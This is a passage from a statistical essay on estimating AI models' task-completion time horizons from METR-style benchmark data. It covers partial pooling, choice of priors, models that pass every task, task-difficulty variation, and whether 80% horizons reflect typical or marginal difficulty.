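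There are still good reasons to pull the estimate toward the trend. In January 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR wrote that he had no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5, published as 4 hours 49 minutes, was 3.5 hours or 6.5. With errors this large, the AI model with the highest estimate is probably there partly by luck. If ten AI models all had true horizons of 6 hours, and each estimate had an independent standard error of 0.64 on the natural-log scale, the highest estimate would typically be about 16 hours. METR gives every AI model the same tasks, so the errors are related and the effect is smaller. Shrinkage removes this exaggeration on average, provided the trend is right.

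The trend is uncertain. Korenblit, a data science student who refitted Moss's statistical model, tried a trend with a bend. The bend fell in early 2024, and ability rose more than seven times as fast afterwards. In a comparison with a straight line, the bent trend received 64% of the weight, but the two fitted almost equally well. An AI model could be above one trend and below the other, so whether pooling raises or lowers its horizon can depend on which trend is used.

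Pooling horizons towards a trend over release dates is also somewhat circular, because it moves them closer to the trend than the original estimates were. A chart of the pooled horizons would make progress look smoother than it is in the data. METR's standard fit avoids this because it doesn't use release dates. When announcing a new AI model's horizon, it seems better to leave the trend out, because for an evaluator looking for dangerous capabilities, missing a jump is worse than reporting a false one. Publishing the horizon both with and without the trend would be better still. Estimating the growth rate requires a trend in any case.

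### Pooling by developer

An analyst can also pool AI models towards others from the same developer. Turkel, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *OpenGameEval*, tested 13 AI models from four developers on 84 game-programming tasks, with 16 runs at each task. They argue that treating the 13 as exchangeable students would understate how closely their results are related, since versions from one developer share training data and methods. Their statistical model divides ability into two parts:

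ability = √ρ × developer's part + √(1 − ρ) × AI model's own part.

Both parts have a variance of 1, so the total variance is 1 for any value of ρ. The fit estimates ρ from the results.

About 79% of the variation in ability was between developers (interval 71% to 87%). The assumed structure did not create this pattern. When Turkel and colleagues removed the developer level, the share was still 76%, and when they shuffled the developer labels at random, it fell to about 25%.

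All the tests took place between May and July 2026, on AI models of similar generations. METR's data cover several years, so a developer's average would be a poor guide to its individual models. OpenAI, for example, made both the GPT-4 version with a 3.6-minute horizon and GPT-5, with a 214-minute horizon. Each developer would need its own trend line, fitted to only a handful of AI models. Pulling estimates towards this line would still treat a sudden advance by that developer as probable noise.

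### Hierarchy and Bayes are separate choices

People often treat hierarchical and Bayesian fitting as one thing, but either is possible without the other.

| | Maximum likelihood | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|
| No pooling | METR's standard fit | A prior for each slope, with centre and spread fixed in advance |
| Partial pooling | μ and τ at their best-fitting values | A posterior for μ and τ as well as the slopes |
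| Complete pooling | Barry's common slope | A common slope with a prior |

METR's old penalty had the same effect as a prior from the top right of the table, with its centre at zero.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, recommends hierarchical Bayesian fits partly because their estimates remain stable with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. It mainly compares them with methods such as t-tests, which are neither hierarchical nor Bayesian. Much of the stability comes from pooling, which hierarchical models fitted by maximum likelihood also provide.

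To do that, the analyst averages over the unknown slopes. Under the two-level model, the separate estimates then follow

bⱼ ~ Normal(μ, τ² + sⱼ²).

In empirical Bayes, the analyst chooses the μ and τ that make the observed estimates most probable, then uses them in the shrinkage formula as if they were known. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses this method to combine an AI system's repeated forecasts for the same question. The paper traces the method to James–Stein estimation, which moves separate estimates towards a common mean to reduce their total squared error.

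*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) fitted a larger hierarchy by maximum likelihood to 166 entries on the leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. Each entry combines an AI model with a scaffold, the program that supplies its tools and prompts. The fit attributed 53% of the variation in ability to the AI models, 38% to the scaffolds and 9% to particular combinations. However, 93 of the 111 AI models appeared in only one scaffold, so for most entries the data could not separate the AI model's contribution from the scaffold's. The fit still produced a split, but the assumed normal distributions largely determined it. Among the 35 entries where AI models and scaffolds overlapped properly, the shares were 81%, 14% and 5%.

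Pooling also gave mixed results in prediction. Bulut's hierarchical model was tested on 36 held-out combinations of an AI model and a scaffold that had both appeared in other entries. Its predicted success rates were off by 7.4 percentage points on average, compared with 13.7 points for adding up unpooled averages for the AI model and the scaffold. Averaging the same AI model's other entries was slightly more accurate than the hierarchical model, with an average error of 7.2 points.

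In Bulut's simulations of leaderboards with 15 AI models and six scaffolds, the maximum-likelihood version's nominal 95% intervals for untried combinations contained the true value only 82% to 92% of the time. Six scaffolds provide little information about how much scaffolds vary in general, and the standard errors did not fully reflect that uncertainty.

A full posterior includes the uncertainty in τ. The 12 OpenAI slopes have an average of 0.87 and a standard deviation of 0.10. If each slope has a standard error of 0.1, errors alone would produce that much variation, so maximum likelihood sets τ to zero and gives all 12 AI models the same slope. With a prior that makes all values of τ equally likely, the posterior median of τ is about 0.05, and there is a 5% chance that τ is above 0.13.

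The value of τ matters for an AI model whose slope, fitted separately, is 0.5 with a standard error of 0.2. If τ is zero, the model's pooled slope is 0.87, and with a 50% horizon of 240 minutes its 80% horizon is 49 minutes. If τ is 0.13, the pooled slope is 0.76 and the 80% horizon is 39 minutes. A Bayesian fit averages over the possible values of τ and μ according to their posterior probability, so its interval for the AI model is wider than one that treats τ as zero.

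This advantage shrinks as the number of groups grows. Nguyen and Fithian used maximum likelihood for a hierarchy over METR's 228 tasks, and that many tasks give a much more precise estimate of a spread than two dozen AI models or four developers can.

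## Choosing priors on slopes, horizons and spreads

A Bayesian fit needs a prior for every unknown, including the spread of slopes. Priors may introduce error, but a fit meant to use maximum likelihood can also contain one, as METR's did by accident until March 2026.

### METR's accidental prior

According to METR, its code gave each AI model the slope and horizon that maximised

C Σ w [S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p)] − β², with C = 10.

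The sum is the weighted log-likelihood, and the β² at the end was the mistake. Dividing everything by C doesn't move the maximum, so the code was maximising the weighted log-likelihood minus β²/C. The logarithm of a normal prior on β with mean zero and standard deviation τ is −β²/(2τ²) plus a constant, so the penalty matches this prior when τ² = C/2. METR's penalised estimate was therefore the peak of a posterior under a normal prior that made zero the most probable slope.

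The strength of the penalty depends on the scale of the weights. With 228 tasks in 79 families of 1 to 20, METR's weights add up to somewhere between 106 and 134. If the code uses them at that scale, C = 10 gives a τ of 2.2, and by the shrinkage formula a slope with a standard error of 0.1 would keep 99.8% of its value. If the code rescales them to add up to 1, it divides the log-likelihood by their original sum but leaves the penalty unchanged, so τ drops to about 0.2 and the same slope loses a fifth of its value. METR gives the formula for the weights only up to a constant factor, so the scale is unknown, but a loss of 0.2% could not have produced the changes that followed the correction. The same penalty is also about half as strong on base-2 slopes as on natural-log slopes.

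Removing the penalty lowered recent AI models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, and it changed earlier AI models' 80% horizons by more than that. The penalty had made every curve too shallow, which lengthens a strong AI model's 50% horizon, just as failures on very short tasks do, and shortens a weak one's. The 80% horizons had been too short almost everywhere. (METR's code still contains the penalty, but with C = 100,000, which makes the implied prior 100 times wider and has no practical effect.)

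Pulling slopes towards something was not the problem, as the success of the common slope on held-out tasks suggests. The problem was pulling them towards zero. Take an AI model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a separate slope of 0.6, with a standard error of 0.1, and hold the 50% horizon fixed:

| Prior on the slope | Estimated slope | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 71 min |
| Centred on 0, standard deviation 0.2 | 0.48 | 40 min |
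| Centred on 0.84, standard deviation 0.2 | 0.65 | 85 min |

The priors in the last two rows are equally strong, and they move the 80% horizon in opposite directions. The 0.84 is the common slope from METR's data.

### Slopes

A normal prior centred on zero gives half its probability to negative slopes, which would mean that the AI model does better as tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian rule this out by requiring every slope to be positive, because a horizon is well defined only if success falls with length.

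In ordinary item response theory, where each slope belongs to a task, the case for requiring positive slopes is less clear. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) uses normal priors for the slopes of benchmark questions, which allows negative slopes. These may help catch questions with a wrong answer key, which stronger AI models would fail more often. Turkel and colleagues estimate the logarithm of each slope, which forces the slope to be positive, and they note that they assumed this rather than found it.

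*Reducing Attenuation Bias in Regression Analyses Involving Rating Scale Data* lists the usual positive priors. One is flat over all positive numbers, another is log-normal, and a third is a normal distribution with mean and variance 1, cut off at zero. None of these is easy to judge as a statement about β. They are much easier to judge as statements about the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon, which equals 4^(1/β):

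| Prior on β | Middle 95% of slopes | Ratio of 50% to 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Normal with mean 1 and variance 1, cut off at zero | 0.08 to 3.0 | 1.6 to 16 million |
| Log-normal, median 1, log standard deviation 1 | 0.14 to 7.1 | 1.2 to 19,000 |
| Log-normal, median 0.8, log standard deviation 0.3 | 0.44 to 1.44 | 2.6 to 23 |

For an AI model with a 50% horizon of four hours, the prior in the middle row allows an 80% horizon anywhere from under a second to over three hours. The truncated normal is worse, because it gives a fair amount of probability to slopes close to zero. The prior in the last row covers METR's published ratios, most of which lie between 3.5 and 11, and also allows for ratios outside the published range.

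König, Spoden and Frey (2022), in *Robustness of the performance of the optimized hierarchical two-parameter logistic IRT model*, describe the prior in the middle row as widely used in educational testing, and they give 0.5 to 3 as the typical range of slopes for exam questions. But a default copied from educational testing has the wrong units for METR's slopes. An exam slope measures how fast success rises with a student's ability, on a scale where students have a standard deviation of 1, while METR's slopes measure how fast success falls with the logarithm of human time.

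### Horizons

Horizons range over many orders of magnitude, so the prior belongs on ln h. A flat prior on h itself, between zero and 1,000 hours, would put 97% of its probability above 30 hours, beyond every task in METR's suite. A normal prior on ln h, centred on one hour with a standard deviation of 3, gives a 95% range from 10 seconds to 15 days. That is wide enough for most of the AI models on METR's chart, from the early GPTs onwards. (With a trend over release dates in the hierarchy, the prior goes on the trend instead.)

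In the standard regression form, the log-odds of success are a − β ln t and the horizon is e^(a/β), so a prior on the intercept a is also a prior on the horizon. A Normal(0, 1) prior on a can therefore be much more restrictive than it looks. With time in minutes and a slope of 0.84, it gives the horizon a 95% range of 6 seconds to 10 minutes, which makes almost every AI model since 2024 an extreme outlier. With time in hours, the same prior gives a range of 6 minutes to 10 hours.

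### Spreads

The remaining priors are for the spreads in the hierarchy, such as τ for the slopes. Older work often used an inverse gamma prior for the variance because it makes the calculation easy. König and colleagues note that statisticians now frequently advise against it. The inverse gamma puts very little probability near zero, so it behaves badly when the true spread is small, which may be the case for METR's slopes.

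The 12 OpenAI slopes from the previous section show how serious the problem is. Their standard deviation is 0.10, and the example assumed a standard error of 0.1 for each. Half-normal and half-Cauchy distributions are the positive halves of bell-shaped curves centred on zero, and the half-Cauchy has a much longer tail.

| Prior | Posterior median of τ |
|---|---|
| Flat on τ | 0.05 |
| Half-normal on τ, scale 0.2 | 0.04 |
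| Half-Cauchy on τ, scale 1 | 0.05 |
| Inverse gamma on τ², shape 1, scale 0.5 | 0.31 |

The inverse gamma settings in the last row are strongly informative on this scale, although they are among those that König and colleagues label weakly informative. They give τ only a 0.4% chance of being below 0.3. For the AI model with a separate slope of 0.5 and a standard error of 0.2, raising τ from 0.05 to 0.31 nearly eliminates pooling and lowers the 80% horizon from 47 minutes to 25.

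Recent work mostly uses the better-behaved alternatives. *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (2025) uses half-Cauchy priors with scale 1 for the spreads of both slopes and difficulties, and Turkel and colleagues use half-normal priors. With a dozen or more AI models, the choice between the two hardly matters. With four developers it might, because the half-Cauchy puts 5% probability on spreads more than 12.7 times its scale, and four groups provide little evidence against spreads that large.

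Simulations with known true values support hierarchical priors in general. Natesan, Nandakumar and colleagues (2016), in *Bayesian Prior Choice in IRT Estimation Using MCMC and Variational Bayes*, found that vague priors gave large errors or failed to converge, and advised against them. Hierarchical priors were among the most accurate for abilities, and *BRIDGE* follows this work in its fit. *HBMIRT*, which provides software for hierarchical fits, reports less bias and smaller errors with hierarchical priors than with fixed priors or maximum likelihood, particularly in small and medium samples. König and colleagues tested 864 combinations of conditions, with 100 simulated datasets for each, and found that half-Cauchy or exponential priors gave unbiased estimates with as few as 50 respondents. In AI evaluation the respondents are AI models, and METR's dataset has 26 of them, so these results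 are encouraging but don't quite cover the sample sizes that evaluators have.

### Simulating from the prior

Priors that look reasonable one at a time can together allow implausible values. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) uses log-normal slopes, with a Normal(0, 1) prior for their centre on the log scale and a half-normal prior with scale 1 for their spread. Together these give a 95% range of about 0.06 to 16 for a single slope. That range may suit the paper's own scale, but on METR's scale a slope of 0.06 would make the 50% horizon billions of times the 80% horizon.

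An analyst can find this out before fitting anything, by using the priors to invent data:

1. Draw a centre and spread for the slopes, then a slope and a horizon for an imaginary AI model.
2. Compute its chance of passing each task in the suite.
3. Draw a pass or a fail for each run.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times, and ask whether the invented results look like those of possible AI systems.

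With the log-normal slope prior in the last row of the earlier table and the horizon prior centred on one hour, about 13% of imaginary AI models have horizons beyond 30 hours. An imaginary AI model with a 12-hour horizon fails one-minute tasks between 1 time in 20 and 1 time in 13,000. Both results seem acceptable, but if anything the failure rates on easy tasks are too low, given how often real AI models fail them. That is a reason to change the curve rather than the prior.

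In the last step, the analyst should compare against what is believable, not against the results about to be fitted, because tuning the prior to reproduce those results would use the data twice. The median slope of 0.8 is open to this criticism, since it comes from METR's data. A hierarchical fit addresses this by estimating the centre of the slopes under a wider prior.

### When an AI model passes every task

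If an AI model passes every task in the suite, its horizon h has no finite maximum-likelihood estimate, because under the logistic curve the probability of passing each task keeps rising towards 1 as h grows. METR's bootstrap doesn't solve this, because every resampled suite also consists entirely of passes. A flat prior on ln h doesn't solve it either, because the likelihood levels off instead of falling as h grows, so the posterior integrates to infinity and is not a probability distribution.

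When a model passes every task, a proper prior still gives an estimate of its horizon h, but much of that estimate comes from the prior. In a simplified case, a model attempts ten unrelated 16-hour tasks once each and passes all ten. The slope is known to be 0.8, and the prior on ln h is normal and centred on h = 1 hour.

| Standard deviation of prior | Prior 95% range | Posterior median | Posterior 95% interval |
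|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 minute to 50 hours | 6 days | 26 hours to 62 days |
| 3 | 10 seconds to 15 days | 19 days | 46 hours to 1.6 years |
| 4 | 1 second to 106 days | 44 days | 67 hours to 14 years |

Days and years here are made up of 24-hour days, not working days. The ten passes put a rough lower limit on the horizon, because they would be very unlikely if it were short, but they are no evidence against a long one. The upper limit is 80 times higher in the bottom row than in the top row, entirely because of the prior.

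If the AI model passes only five of the ten tasks, the posterior medians under the same three priors are about 11, 13 and 14 hours, and the upper limits run from about 46 to 66 hours. Observing a few failures constrains the estimate more than refining the prior does.

In a real fit the slope is also unknown, and if an AI model passes every task, its results don't determine the slope either. Once the horizon is longer than every task, a steeper curve always fits those results better, so the slope has to come from the other AI models through pooling, or from its prior.

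If an AI model passes every task up to 30 hours long, adding a thousand ten-minute tasks would do almost nothing to narrow the estimate of its horizon. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) describes a closely related problem in estimating how often someone with no ability would answer an exam question correctly. For a question that 92.4% of examinees got right, there were too few failures to estimate this rate, so the estimate followed the prior. A uniform prior gave 82%, although random guessing among the question's five options would give 20%. Raising the number of questions from 4 to 40 made the ability estimates of weak examinees much more precise but left the estimates for the original questions just as sensitive to the prior.

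The strongest AI models on METR's 228-task suite are close to this situation, which is why METR warns about measurements above 16 hours. Tasks that no AI model solves present the opposite problem, because their difficulty has no finite estimate. *BRIDGE* leaves such tasks out of its cybersecurity benchmark. Turkel and colleagues keep them, and count 0 passes out of 16 as ½ and 16 passes as 15½ so that no result is completely one-sided. They describe this adjustment as a deliberate bias, and it acts as a small extra prior.

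### Refitting under other priors

A credible interval doesn't show how much of it comes from the prior. Refitting with other priors and publishing the results side by side makes this visible, and *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* recommends always doing so for parameters as weakly determined as its own. For horizons, it would make sense to halve and double the standard deviation of the prior on ln h, then do the same for the scale of the prior on τ.

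Turkel and colleagues provide a good example. Their prior for the spread of task difficulties was half-normal with scale 0.5, which implies only a 0.3% chance of a spread above 1.5. The posterior mean was 1.5 all the same, so prior and data were in open conflict. They refitted with a scale of 10 and loosened the other priors on the tasks as well:

| Quantity | Original priors | Loose priors |
|---|---|---|
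| Range of task difficulties | −2.2 to 3.1 | −11.1 to 16.0 |
| Median slope of a task | 1.96 | 0.42 |
| Difficulty of the six unsolved tasks | about 2.3 | about 11.8 |
| Share of ability variation between developers | 79.2% | 79.3% |

The order of the tasks, by difficulty or by slope, hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.999 for each), so Turkel and colleagues draw conclusions from the rankings and not from the sizes. This approach doesn't work for horizons, because people quote a horizon as a size in hours.

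Other analyses have found that the choice of prior matters less. *Unfolding the Network of Peer Grades* (2024) refitted ten simulated datasets under three sets of priors and reached the same conclusions each time. Korenblit raised the prior for the error in METR's estimated task times from 0.8 to 1.25 on the log scale, and the results changed little. Moss did no sensitivity analysis in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, reasoning that there was plenty of data. That is probably right for an AI model in the middle of the range, but much less safe for one near the top. The same post does contain a useful check that needs no refitting, which is to compare a parameter's posterior with its prior. If the two are practically identical, the data contain practically no information about the parameter. Moss found this when fitting a trend in which ability becomes infinite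 on some future date, where the posterior for that date barely differed from its prior.

For an AI model that passes every task, the clearest figure to publish is a lower limit on its horizon. In the ten-task example, an AI model with a horizon below 60 hours would have less than a 5% chance of passing all ten. This limit can be calculated without a prior on the horizon, but the calculation still requires the slope and assumes that task outcomes are independent. An upper limit could be published alongside it only if the report states the prior and shows the result under at least one alternative.

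### Whose opinion

Priors bring the analyst's opinions into the result, but separate maximum-likelihood fits also depend on assumptions, and these are harder to see. METR's penalty was a prior that nobody chose, and it moved some headline figures by up to a fifth. The logistic curve is another assumption. METR wrote in January 2026 that a more flexible curve would be better, but that it had kept the two-parameter one partly because it was easy to understand and because the analysis involves about 300,000 separate fits. There were also too few tasks to support more parameters. These are sensible reasons, but they aren't evidence that the curve has the right shape, and other reasonable curves mostly give recent AI models shorter 50% horizons. Capping task lengths at eight hours, which is also a judgement, lowers these horizons by 10 to 15%.

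Priors are written down, so anyone with the data can change them and refit the curves. An analyst with several defensible priors can still pick the one that gives the preferred answer, which is a real risk when companies and governments care about the result. Fixing the priors before testing a new AI model would remove most of that risk. But if the AI model has never failed a task, the data don't provide an upper limit on its ability, and critics are right that any such limit is a matter of opinion.

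## Allowing tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty

METR's curve uses only a task's length, so it treats all two-hour tasks as equally hard. METR's test results suggest that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. GPT-5 either passed every run or failed every run on about two-thirds of the tasks near its horizon. If it had an even chance on each of those tasks, eight runs at one task would all have the same result less than 1% of the time.

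In its March review, METR (2026) described giving each task its own difficulty as a reasonable change, but one it had not tried because it would have needed a different kind of statistical model. Moss had published such a model in February, and Nguyen and Fithian published another in October.

### From length to difficulty

In METR's fit, the logarithm of the odds of success is β (ln h − ln t). The more general version replaces ln t with a difficulty dᵢ for each task i:

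log-odds = β (ln h − dᵢ), with dᵢ = f(ln tᵢ) + uᵢ and uᵢ ~ Normal(0, δ²).

The function f gives the average difficulty of tasks of a given length. The deviation uᵢ is how much harder task i is than that average, and δ is the typical size of the deviations. Setting f(ln t) = ln t and δ = 0 gives METR's curve. With the same f but a nonzero δ, each deviation can be converted into a difference in task length. A deviation of 0.69, for example, makes a task as hard as an average task twice its length.

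Fitting each AI model separately can't show which tasks are unusually hard for their length. When one AI model fails a one-hour task, the task may be unusually hard or the AI model may be weak, and its own results give little help in deciding which. If a dozen AI models attempt the task and do worse on it than on other one-hour tasks, the task is probably hard. Partial pooling, applied here to tasks instead of AI models, pulls each task's estimated difficulty towards the average for its length, most strongly for tasks with few results. A task that no AI model has passed still gets a finite difficulty, because its length acts as a prior.

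### Moss's statistical model

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* uses a straight line for f and gives each task its own slope and difficulty, as in the usual two-parameter item response model. The fit is Bayesian, treats the human times as exact, and includes a trend in ability over release dates for forecasting.

Moss's posterior median for the standard deviation of difficulty among tasks of the same length is equivalent to a factor of 4.7 in task length. A ten-minute task that is one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average 47-minute task, and one that is two standard deviations harder is comparable to an average task of nearly four hours. About two-thirds of tasks of any given length fall within one standard deviation of the average, a range of difficulty equivalent to a factor of 22 in task length.

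*BRIDGE* provides a rough check on Moss's 4.7 from a different fit. It estimates task difficulties without using the human times. It also counts an AI model as passing a task if the model passes at least half its runs, which discards most of the information in the repeated runs. On METR's original 170 tasks, the estimated difficulties account for 81% of the variance in log human time. If the task lengths are spread evenly over about 17 doublings, the unexplained variance corresponds to a factor of four or five in length, so Moss's figure looks about right.

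### Nguyen and Fithian's two models

Nguyen and Fithian start from the common-slope logistic fit, which they use as their baseline, and relax it in two stages.

Model 1 only lets the line bend. The log-odds of success for AI model j on a task of length t are

αⱼ − β f(log₂ t),

where αⱼ is the AI model's ability and f is a spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces joined at four interior points. Nguyen and Fithian require f to rise with length, and they fix its values at the shortest and longest tasks to set the scale. All tasks of the same length are still equally hard. To get a 50% horizon, the analyst finds the difficulty at which an AI model's chance is one half, and reads the matching length off f.

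Every AI model shares the same f. METR had already tried a curve that could bend but never rise. It fitted the curve to each AI model separately, and the result did not beat the common-slope logistic. Nguyen and Fithian think this was probably because of the separate fitting. One AI model has too few results to show where its curve bends, but a pattern emerges when the curves for 26 AI models all bend at the same task lengths.

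Model 2 adds the differences between tasks. Each task's difficulty is the sum of three terms:

θᵢ = f(log₂ tᵢ) + family deviation + task deviation.

Both deviations are normally distributed with mean zero, and their spreads can change with task length. The family deviation accounts for similar tasks tending to be hard or easy together, so Model 2 doesn't need METR's square-root weights. Nguyen and Fithian fit this hierarchical model by maximum likelihood rather than Bayesian inference, using an algorithm that alternates between estimating the difficulties from the current parameters and re-estimating the parameters from the difficulties.

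| Fit | Difficulty of a task | Slope | Runs at one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's standard fit | Log length | One per AI model | Independent |
| Baseline | Log length | Shared | Independent |
| Model 1 | Shared curve in log length | Shared | Independent |
| Model 2 | Shared curve, plus family and task deviations | Shared | Correlated |
| Moss | Straight line in log length, plus task deviation | One per task | Independent, given the task's difficulty |

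Models 1 and 2 both score better than the baseline on all 12 of Nguyen and Fithian's measures of prediction for held-out task families. The advantage comes mostly from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual AI models the intervals are too wide to rule out no improvement. Model 1 beats the baseline without letting tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so much of the gain must come from letting the curve bend.

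### Why repeated runs agree

Differences in difficulty explain only part of the agreement between runs. Suppose difficulty shifts the log-odds with a standard deviation of 2, which is a large spread. On tasks at an AI model's 50% horizon, eight runs would then all pass or all fail about 27% of the time. GPT-5's runs agreed on about two-thirds of such tasks.

The rest could come from quirks of particular pairs. An AI model may reliably pass a task that stronger ones fail, perhaps because its developer trained it on something similar. One ability per AI model and one difficulty per task cannot express this, so Model 2 has another layer. If ability and difficulty predict a chance q of passing, the actual chance for that AI model on that task is a random draw from

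Beta(qφ, (1 − q)φ), with φ = (1 − ρ)/ρ,

and the runs are independent given the draw. The parameter ρ is the correlation between two runs by the same AI model at the same task, once their ability and difficulty are known. For q = 50%, its effect on eight runs is:

| Correlation ρ | Chance that all eight runs agree | Equivalent number of independent runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 8 |
| 0.1 | 4.5% | 4.7 |
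| 0.5 | 39% | 1.8 |

The beta-binomial curve in METR's March review was a simpler version of this, with ρ in effect fixed at 0.1. Nguyen and Fithian estimate ρ from the data. Under the baseline, with independent runs, about 60% of all sets of runs should be unanimous, and 83% are. (The 60% is so high because many pairs match a strong AI model with an easy task, or a weak one with a hard task.)

When runs are correlated, the fit gives less weight to an AI model's eighth attempt at a task, which mostly repeats what the first few showed. At ρ = 0.5, a thousand runs at one task would provide about as much information as two independent runs. The correlation affects the success curves only through the weight that the fit gives to each set of runs, since the beta distribution keeps the average success rate at q for any ρ.

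### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

The fitted f is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. Tasks in that range differ in difficulty, but their length barely helps predict which are harder. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that a pattern like this may mean either that difficulty in that range is hard to predict from any variable or that human time is the wrong predictor.

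*BRIDGE* reported a linear relation and Moss saw little curvature, but neither result is strong evidence against a flat stretch. The flat stretch covers about 4 of the 17 doublings between the shortest and longest tasks, so a straight line can fit well overall and still be wrong there. The held-out scores favour the flat stretch, but they come from the same 228 tasks that produced it, and it might not appear in a different set of 2-to-30-minute tasks.

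If the bend is real, horizons in this range are hard to measure. A small error in the log-odds moves the point where a curve crosses 50%, and it moves that point further when the curve is flatter. An error of 0.2 in the log-odds changes the horizon by a factor of 1.3 where the slope is 0.84, and by a factor of 7 where the slope is only 0.1.

The most affected AI models are those from the GPT-4 period, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of their new horizons fall outside METR's published 95% intervals. The observed success rates have a flat stretch that the logistic baseline doesn't reproduce. By Model 2's estimates, an AI model with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly more likely to pass tasks of any given length than one with a 4-minute horizon.

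Model 2's ability estimates, by contrast, match the logarithms of METR's horizons with an R² of 0.996 after a linear rescaling, a closer match than Model 2's own horizons give. Each ability estimate depends on results at every task length, so one flat stretch has little effect on it. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that METR may inadvertently be estimating general ability on these tasks and reporting it in minutes. If so, METR's chart ranks AI models well, but a horizon of 8 minutes doesn't mean that the AI model passes half of all 8-minute tasks.

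### Typical and marginal horizons

When tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, an 80% horizon can mean two things. The typical 80% horizon is the task length at which an AI model has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal 80% horizon is the task length at which it has an 80% chance of completing a random task of that length.

Take f to be a straight line again, and write s = βδ for the spread in difficulty on the log-odds scale. For a task of average difficulty, the log-odds are x = β ln(h/t), and the typical success rate is σ(x). The marginal success rate is the average of σ(x − v), where v is normal with mean zero and standard deviation s. This average has no exact formula, but *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) derives a good approximation in three steps:

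1. Replace the logistic curve σ(y) with the cumulative normal curve Φ(y√(π/8)), which has the same height and slope at y = 0.
2. Average over v. For a cumulative normal curve this is exact, and the result is another, shallower one, Φ(x / √(8/π + s²)).
3. Convert back to a logistic curve, which gives σ(x / √(1 + πs²/8)).

The marginal curve is therefore roughly a logistic curve with the same 50% horizon and a shallower slope, β / √(1 + πs²/8).

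For an AI model with h = 240 minutes and β = 0.8, the typical 80% horizon is 240 × (1/4)^(1/0.8), or 42 minutes. With s = 2, the square root is 1.60 and the marginal slope is 0.8/1.60 = 0.50, so the marginal 80% horizon is 240 × (1/4)^(1/0.50), or 15 minutes. Numerical averaging gives almost exactly the same answer.

| Spread s | Equivalent factor in task length | Marginal slope | Marginal 80% horizon |
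|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 42 min |
| 1 | 3.5 | 0.68 | 31 min |
| 2 | 12 | 0.50 | 15 min |
| 3 | 43 | 0.38 | 6 min |

The typical and marginal horizons differ because success rates can't go above 100%. On a 15-minute task of average difficulty, this AI model succeeds 90% of the time. Making the task one standard deviation easier (with s = 2) raises success by 8 percentage points, to 98%, while making it one standard deviation harder lowers success by 35 points, to 55%. At the 50% horizon, the gains and losses balance, so the two horizons are equal. For longer tasks, the effect reverses because some are unusually easy. The model's 20% horizon is 23 hours for a typical task and 64 hours on the marginal definition.

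Moss argues that the marginal horizon is the one that matters in practice, and Barry agrees. Someone about to hand an AI model a one-hour task usually doesn't know whether it is an easy one.

### Whether METR's 80% horizons are ten times too long

In February, Moss claimed that METR's 80% horizons were roughly ten times too long. The argument was that METR ignores variation in difficulty, so its horizons must be typical ones, and that the marginal horizons are far shorter. Moss's figures, in minutes, for two AI models were:

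| 80% horizon | METR | Moss, typical | Moss, marginal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15 | 21 | 0.8 |
| Latest AI model in the data | 42 | 110 | about 5 |

The bottom row gives the figures that Thomas Kwa of METR quoted in reply to Moss, which Kwa thought were for Claude Opus 4.5. Moss put the marginal 80% horizon of leading AI models at roughly 6 minutes. Moss admitted that this sounded short, but was willing to believe it because getting the context and the user's intentions right on a first attempt is hard.

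Kwa replied that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition. When METR fits its curve, the data near one hour include every run on every one-hour task, hard or easy. METR never calculates the average difficulty of one-hour tasks, so it cannot produce a typical horizon. Barry agreed and said that in a fit without separate difficulties, the shape of the curve should reflect the spread in difficulty.

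In the worked example, suppose that the slope for tasks of average difficulty is 0.8 and the spread is 2. METR's fit tracks average success rates, which follow a logistic curve with a slope of about 0.5, so its 80% horizon of 15 minutes is the marginal one. An analyst who mistook the 0.5 for the slope on tasks of average difficulty, and then corrected it for the spread, would count the spread twice and get a horizon of less than 3 minutes.

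Moss conceded that it had been wrong to call METR's horizons typical, but doubted that any method could capture the marginal curve without explicitly averaging over the tasks' difficulties.

Statistical theory mostly supports Kwa and Barry. *Marginally interpretable spatial logistic regression with bridge processes* (2024) describes the bridge distribution, a bell-shaped distribution for which the averaged curve is exactly logistic with a reduced slope. If task difficulties followed this distribution, the form of METR's curve would be exactly right for the marginal success rate, but for normally distributed difficulties it is only approximately right. *Designs for generalized linear models with random block effects* (2014) credits Zeger and colleagues in 1988 with a version of the reduced-slope formula that has 0.346 in place of π/8. Using 0.346 would change the 15 minutes in the example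 to between 16 and 17.

The theory also gives some support to Moss's doubt. The reduction is the same at every length only if the spread in difficulty is too. If long tasks vary more in difficulty than short ones, the averaged curve flattens more at one end than the other, and no single logistic curve fits it. Estimates from a real dataset also may not follow the formula closely. In a depression trial discussed in *Analyzing Incomplete Discrete Longitudinal Clinical Trial Data*, the formula predicted that the two kinds of coefficient would differ by a factor of about 2.5. The fitted coefficients showed the same general tendency but did not match that factor.

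METR's data allow a more direct test, because the share of tasks of about a given length that an AI model passes is an estimate of its marginal success rate. The local regression in METR's March review is close to such a count and assumes no shape for the whole curve. For Claude Opus 4.6, the review's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 67 minutes by local regression and 70 minutes by the standard logistic fit. Local regression smooths heavily, since each estimate draws on half of the tasks, but this would be unlikely to hide a tenfold error.

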